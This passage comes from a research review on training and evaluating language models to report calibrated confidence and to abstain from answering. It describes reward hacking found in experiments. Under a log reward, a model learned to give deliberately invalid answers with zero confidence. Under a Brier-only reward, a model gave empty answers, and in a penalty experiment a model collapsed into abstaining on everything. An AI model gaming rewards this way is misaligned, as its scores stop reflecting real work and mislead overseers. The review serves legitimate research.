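| Knows which answers are right | 60% | 100% on right ones, 0% on wrong ones | +60 | +60 |

The overconfident model answers everything and loses many points, even though it follows the rule. The second model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it still gains points at t = 0.75 because the questions are easy enough for it. Like the fee-and-penalty contract for experts, the rule deters only those who know they are ignorant.

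An evaluator can distinguish these cases with four checks, most of which Moon recommends in some form. The abstention rate shows whether the model treats abstaining as a possible reply. Alone, it is weak evidence about the threshold, since one line of formatting can raise it to 91%.

Testing how a model responds to the threshold requires asking it the same questions at several values of t. As t rises, the share of questions the model answers should never rise, and the model should not answer a question that it declined at a lower t. A model that abstains on everything passes both tests, so they are useful only together with the abstention rate.

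Accuracy on answered items should be above t. The evaluator should also make the model guess on the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did. If these guesses are right as often as the answers it volunteered, the model can't usefully tell which answers to withhold. GPT-5-mini does well on this check on SimpleQA, with 43% accuracy on volunteered answers and roughly 9% on the guesses. The second model in the table would fail the check at any threshold where it answered only some of the questions, because it could only choose them at random.

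A model's gain over always abstaining is c(a − t) points per question, where c is the share of questions it answers, a is its accuracy on those questions, and t is the threshold. A model that answers 40% of the questions with 85% accuracy at t = 0.75 gains 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 points per question. But a positive result doesn't prove that the model followed the threshold. With the added line, Moon's small models answered only about 9% of the questions at t = 0.75 and got 84% of those right. They scored slightly better than if they had always abstained, even though they had answered about as many questions at t = 0.5.

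## Training experiments: rewarding models for calibrated confidence

Stating a penalty in a prompt does not change a model's parameters, and many trained models barely respond to it. Researchers have therefore built penalties into training, where they can change how a model reports its confidence and when it declines to answer.

### Why correctness-only training gives no reason to report doubt

In reinforcement learning on checked answers, a model answers each question several times, and the training program scores the responses against an answer key. As in the training on news events described earlier, the program then makes responses that score above the average more likely and the others less likely.

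Suppose a model responds to a question 32 times, the number Damani and colleagues used, and is right 8 times. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. Right responses score 0.75 above the average and wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the right answer more common.

Stating doubt doesn't change the reward. A right answer scores 0.75 above the average whether the model adds "I'm 55% sure" or "I'm certain". "I don't know" scores 0.25 below the average, like any wrong answer, so training makes it rarer on every question that the model sometimes gets right.

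Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But when the researchers asked for its confidence, it reported 90% or more for nearly every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

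### Subtracting the Brier score from the reward

Damani and colleagues call their alternative "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards" (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It earns one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the reward works out as follows:

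| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer with a chance p of being right earns p points on average for correctness. If the model reports its confidence honestly, it loses p(1 − p) points on average to the Brier penalty, which leaves p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score but earns zero in total, less than the average for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

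The table compares the results on HotpotQA with averages over six sets of questions that played no part in training, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics:

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
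| Six unfamiliar sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error, and its small loss of accuracy was well within the margin of error of about three points. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was half that of correctness-only training but still large, with an ECE of 0.21. One of these questions was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Both trained models named the wrong person, but the correctness-only model reported 100% confidence and the RLCR model reported 25%.

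The improvement comes more from the reward than from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they gave the model rewarded only for correctness the prompt asking for an analysis, its ECE was still 0.34.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 after correctness-only training.

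### When the reward favours a wrong answer

Replacing the Brier score with the log score would still reward honest confidence, but it could discourage the model from trying to answer correctly. A right answer with confidence q earns 1 + ln q, and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). If the model reports 50% confidence in an answer that has an even chance of being right, it therefore earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

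| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, Brier version | Average reward, log version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log version, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the best honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers would narrow this range but never eliminate it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper rule with bounded penalties avoids this problem if the bonus is large enough.

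The model can exploit the log reward because the model influences the event it forecasts, like a forecaster whose prediction of a bank run causes one. If it forecasts that its answer has a 0% chance of being correct, it can make that forecast come true by writing a wrong answer.

The researchers tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to give an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. Under the log reward, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both zero. Under the Brier reward, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

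This did not happen on HotpotQA, where the model that Damani and colleagues trained with the log reward answered 59.5% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.07. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces. The prompt for the guessing game suggested the invalid answer, but a model answering a factual question may rarely give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

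Removing the bonus for correctness altogether is riskier. When Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered well and rewarded it only for a good Brier score, it began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score but reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Five proper rules, one starting model

The log score is safer as a reward for forecasting news events, because the model can't change whether they happen. Turtel and colleagues used it and four other strictly proper rules to train separate versions of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about past events, then tested each version on 965 new questions. The spherical score, one of the four, divides the probability p given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Two others give extra weight to errors at low probabilities or near 50%.

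| Reward used in training | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average output, in tokens (word fragments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
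| Constant forecast of 28.5%, for comparison | 0.204 | 0 | 0.5 | – |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always gave that probability would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018, and the model trained with the Brier reward beat it by 0.039. All five trained versions had better Brier scores than the untrained model.

All five rules give the best expected reward to an honest forecast, but training ends long before any model reaches that ideal. During training, the size of each adjustment depends on how much the rewards for different forecasts differ. Suppose the model forecasts 2% in one response and 10% in another, and the event happens. The rewards differ by 0.15 under the Brier score and by 1.61 under the log score. For forecasts of 42% and 50%, they differ by 0.09 and 0.17. The log score therefore produces a much larger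 adjustment for an error in a forecast near 0% than for one near 50%, while the adjustments under the Brier score are closer in size.

The rule weighted towards 50% counts an error at 10% less than a thousandth as heavily as one at 50%, so training with it gives the model little reason to distinguish a 5% chance from a 15% chance. Most of the events in the data were unlikely, which may explain why this version had the worst calibration of the five.

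Some training programs also divide the rewards by their spread among the responses to each question, which can make a proper rule reward exaggeration. In the earlier example, a model forecasts 20% in one response and 40% in another. If such events happen 35% of the time, the plain Brier reward is higher on average for the 40% response, which is closer to the true rate.

If the program divides by the spread, the better response gets the same credit whether it scored higher by a wide or a narrow margin. The 20% response scores higher 65% of the time, so training now favours 20%. With more responses per question the distortion is less simple, but the scale of the reward still changes from one question to the next. Like Turtel and colleagues, Damani and colleagues left out the division.

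Small differences between the trained versions may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, but they ran the Brier and log training three times each. The average Brier score was 0.166 with the Brier reward and 0.165 with the log reward, while scores in the three Brier-reward runs ranged from 0.164 to 0.168. The average AUROC was 0.740 for both rewards. The log reward had a larger advantage in calibration, with an average ECE of 0.043, compared with 0.066 for the Brier reward.

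The amount the versions wrote also varied by a factor of about seven, so some had more room to reason before forecasting. The experiment used one starting model, one set of questions and one group of training settings, which might suit some rules better than others. Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions.

### Training the confidence number directly

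Reinforcement learning has to sample many responses to find out which confidence reports score well. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the probabilities a model computes before it writes a number. After the model answers a question, the training program reads the model's probability of writing each confidence from 0% to 100%. It then calculates the Brier score for each confidence and averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities.

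Suppose the model is equally likely to write 90% or 30%, and its answer is wrong. The weighted average of the squared errors is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45, and training lowers it by making the model more likely to write 30% and less likely to write 90%. Over many questions, the model minimizes the expected average by always writing the available number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only 2,000 training questions and about four minutes on four graphics processors.

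Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. Expected calibration error on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy often dropped a little, because changing the parameters that produce the confidence also changes the answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA, and Ministral's fell from 67.7% to 62.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps.

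### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other researchers reward abstention instead of a confidence number. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether stating a penalty in the prompt was enough to make models abstain. They gave eleven frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 25, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question, while one that always abstains scores zero.

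Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above 50% when the penalty is 1 point, or above about 91% when the penalty is 10.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

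With a larger penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, but later on only about 10% of them. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

With a penalty of 20 points per error, the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle, while the model that always abstained earned zero. The training method probably explains why that model kept abstaining. Early on, it makes so many errors that answering scores worse than abstaining, so training favours abstention. Once every response to a puzzle is "I don't know", all the scores are zero and none is above average, so training does not move the model back towards answering. Damani and colleagues similarly warn that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them and so stop improving.

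On harder school-competition mathematics, the somewhat larger Qwen3.5-4B showed the same trade-off without collapsing. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions and raised abstention from almost zero to 34.4%. The share of right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is ten points but not if it is one.

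The developer has to choose the penalty before training. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model on penalties from 0 to 10 and stating the current penalty in each prompt. The model learned to adjust to the stated penalty only weakly. Its abstention rate rose by 8 percentage points as the penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

Abstention also depended partly on chance. Mohamadi and colleagues put each question to the logic-puzzle model with a penalty of 1 up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model solved nearly four fifths of the puzzles it had first declined, although a 50% chance of being right would have justified answering.

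### Training a separate checker

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training Qwen3-14B to abstain with training a separate checker for its answers, using short factual questions. Their reward made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above a threshold. They trained at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested at 0.65 and 0.85 to see whether the model could generalize to thresholds it hadn't been trained on.

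Terven and colleagues made the checker by training a copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer was right, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They used 500 more questions to convert its judgments into calibrated probabilities, and a program showed an answer only if its probability was above t. They compared this with a simpler filter in which the original model judged its own answers, with the same kind of calibration.

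On TriviaQA, the checker raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong ones in both cases. The main grading required an exact match, so some of the errors may have been right answers in an unexpected wording, but a partial check by people supported the result.

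The four versions of reinforcement learning produced no consistent improvement. This is weak evidence against the approach, because each run used only 504 questions, while Mohamadi and colleagues trained on 80,000 puzzles. The checker also transferred only partly to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where it did better than the simpler filter but worse than always abstaining.

### Knowledge of errors or a learned base rate

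A model can reduce its calibration error by learning how often it is right and reporting that number every time, like the base-rate forecaster. Damani and colleagues trained a model that came close to doing this. They started from the correctness-only model and applied the Brier reward only to the part of each response that analysed the answer and stated a confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53. Its Brier score was 0.24, the same as if it had reported its average accuracy, 62%, for every answer.

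Full RLCR did better than a constant report, but by less than the fall in ECE suggests. It improved the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21. The correctness-only model would have scored 0.23 if it had reported its own accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so learning the base rate would account for most of the gain. The rest comes from telling right answers from wrong ones, which the AUROC of 0.69 also shows. With another model, OLMo 2 7B, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.24 on HotpotQA, no better than a constant report.

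Changing the difficulty of the questions gives a stricter test. Two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one paragraph needed to answer them, and the RLCR model answered 44.4% of a similar mix of new questions correctly. On questions with all the needed paragraphs, it was right 62.1% of the time, so its ECE would have been about 0.18 if it had learned only to report 44% confidence. Its actual ECE on those questions was 0.03, which shows that its confidence rose when it had the evidence. On the mixed questions, its AUROC was 0.80, perhaps because a missing paragraph is easier to detect than a mistake in reasoning.

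On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the RLCR model kept much of its ability to rank its answers but often chose the wrong level of confidence:

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always reported its accuracy on that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
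| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The RLCR model clearly beat a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy on each set only on TriviaQA. That baseline is demanding because nobody knows the accuracy on a new set before marking some answers. But the comparison shows that the model adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. It was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. If nearly all its calibration error on each set was in that direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points.

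ECE alone is misleading on CommonsenseQA. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09, much lower than the RLCR model's, because it reported near-certainty on every question and the questions happened to be easy. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was useless for finding its mistakes.

Training on forecasting questions also taught models a mixture of the base rate and knowledge about individual events. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement in the Brier score into less systematic bias, less random noise and more information about which events happen. For the model trained with the Brier reward, reduced bias accounted for about 58% of the improvement and added information for 37%. For the model trained with the log reward, added information accounted for only 13%. Since the trained models gave low probabilities more often, much of the reduced bias probably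 came from learning that most of these events do not happen. The base rate was nearly the same in training (27.0%) as in the test (28.5%), so the experiment can't show how well the models would forecast where it differs.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the training questions by training Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA. Its ECE on HotpotQA was then 0.23, compared with 0.04 after training on HotpotQA, and its AUROC there was 0.66, slightly below the untrained model's 0.69. Training on HotpotQA transferred better, raising AUROC on GSM8K from 0.50 to 0.70, which the model could not have achieved by reporting the same confidence for every answer.

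A model may achieve a high AUROC by learning which questions are hard for models in general, without special access to its own errors. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state its confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a larger model. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama's AUROC for those answers was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. In another test, the trained Llama stated its confidence before answering. Its average AUROC was 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 it achieved when it answered first, so most of the useful signal was available before it had written an answer.
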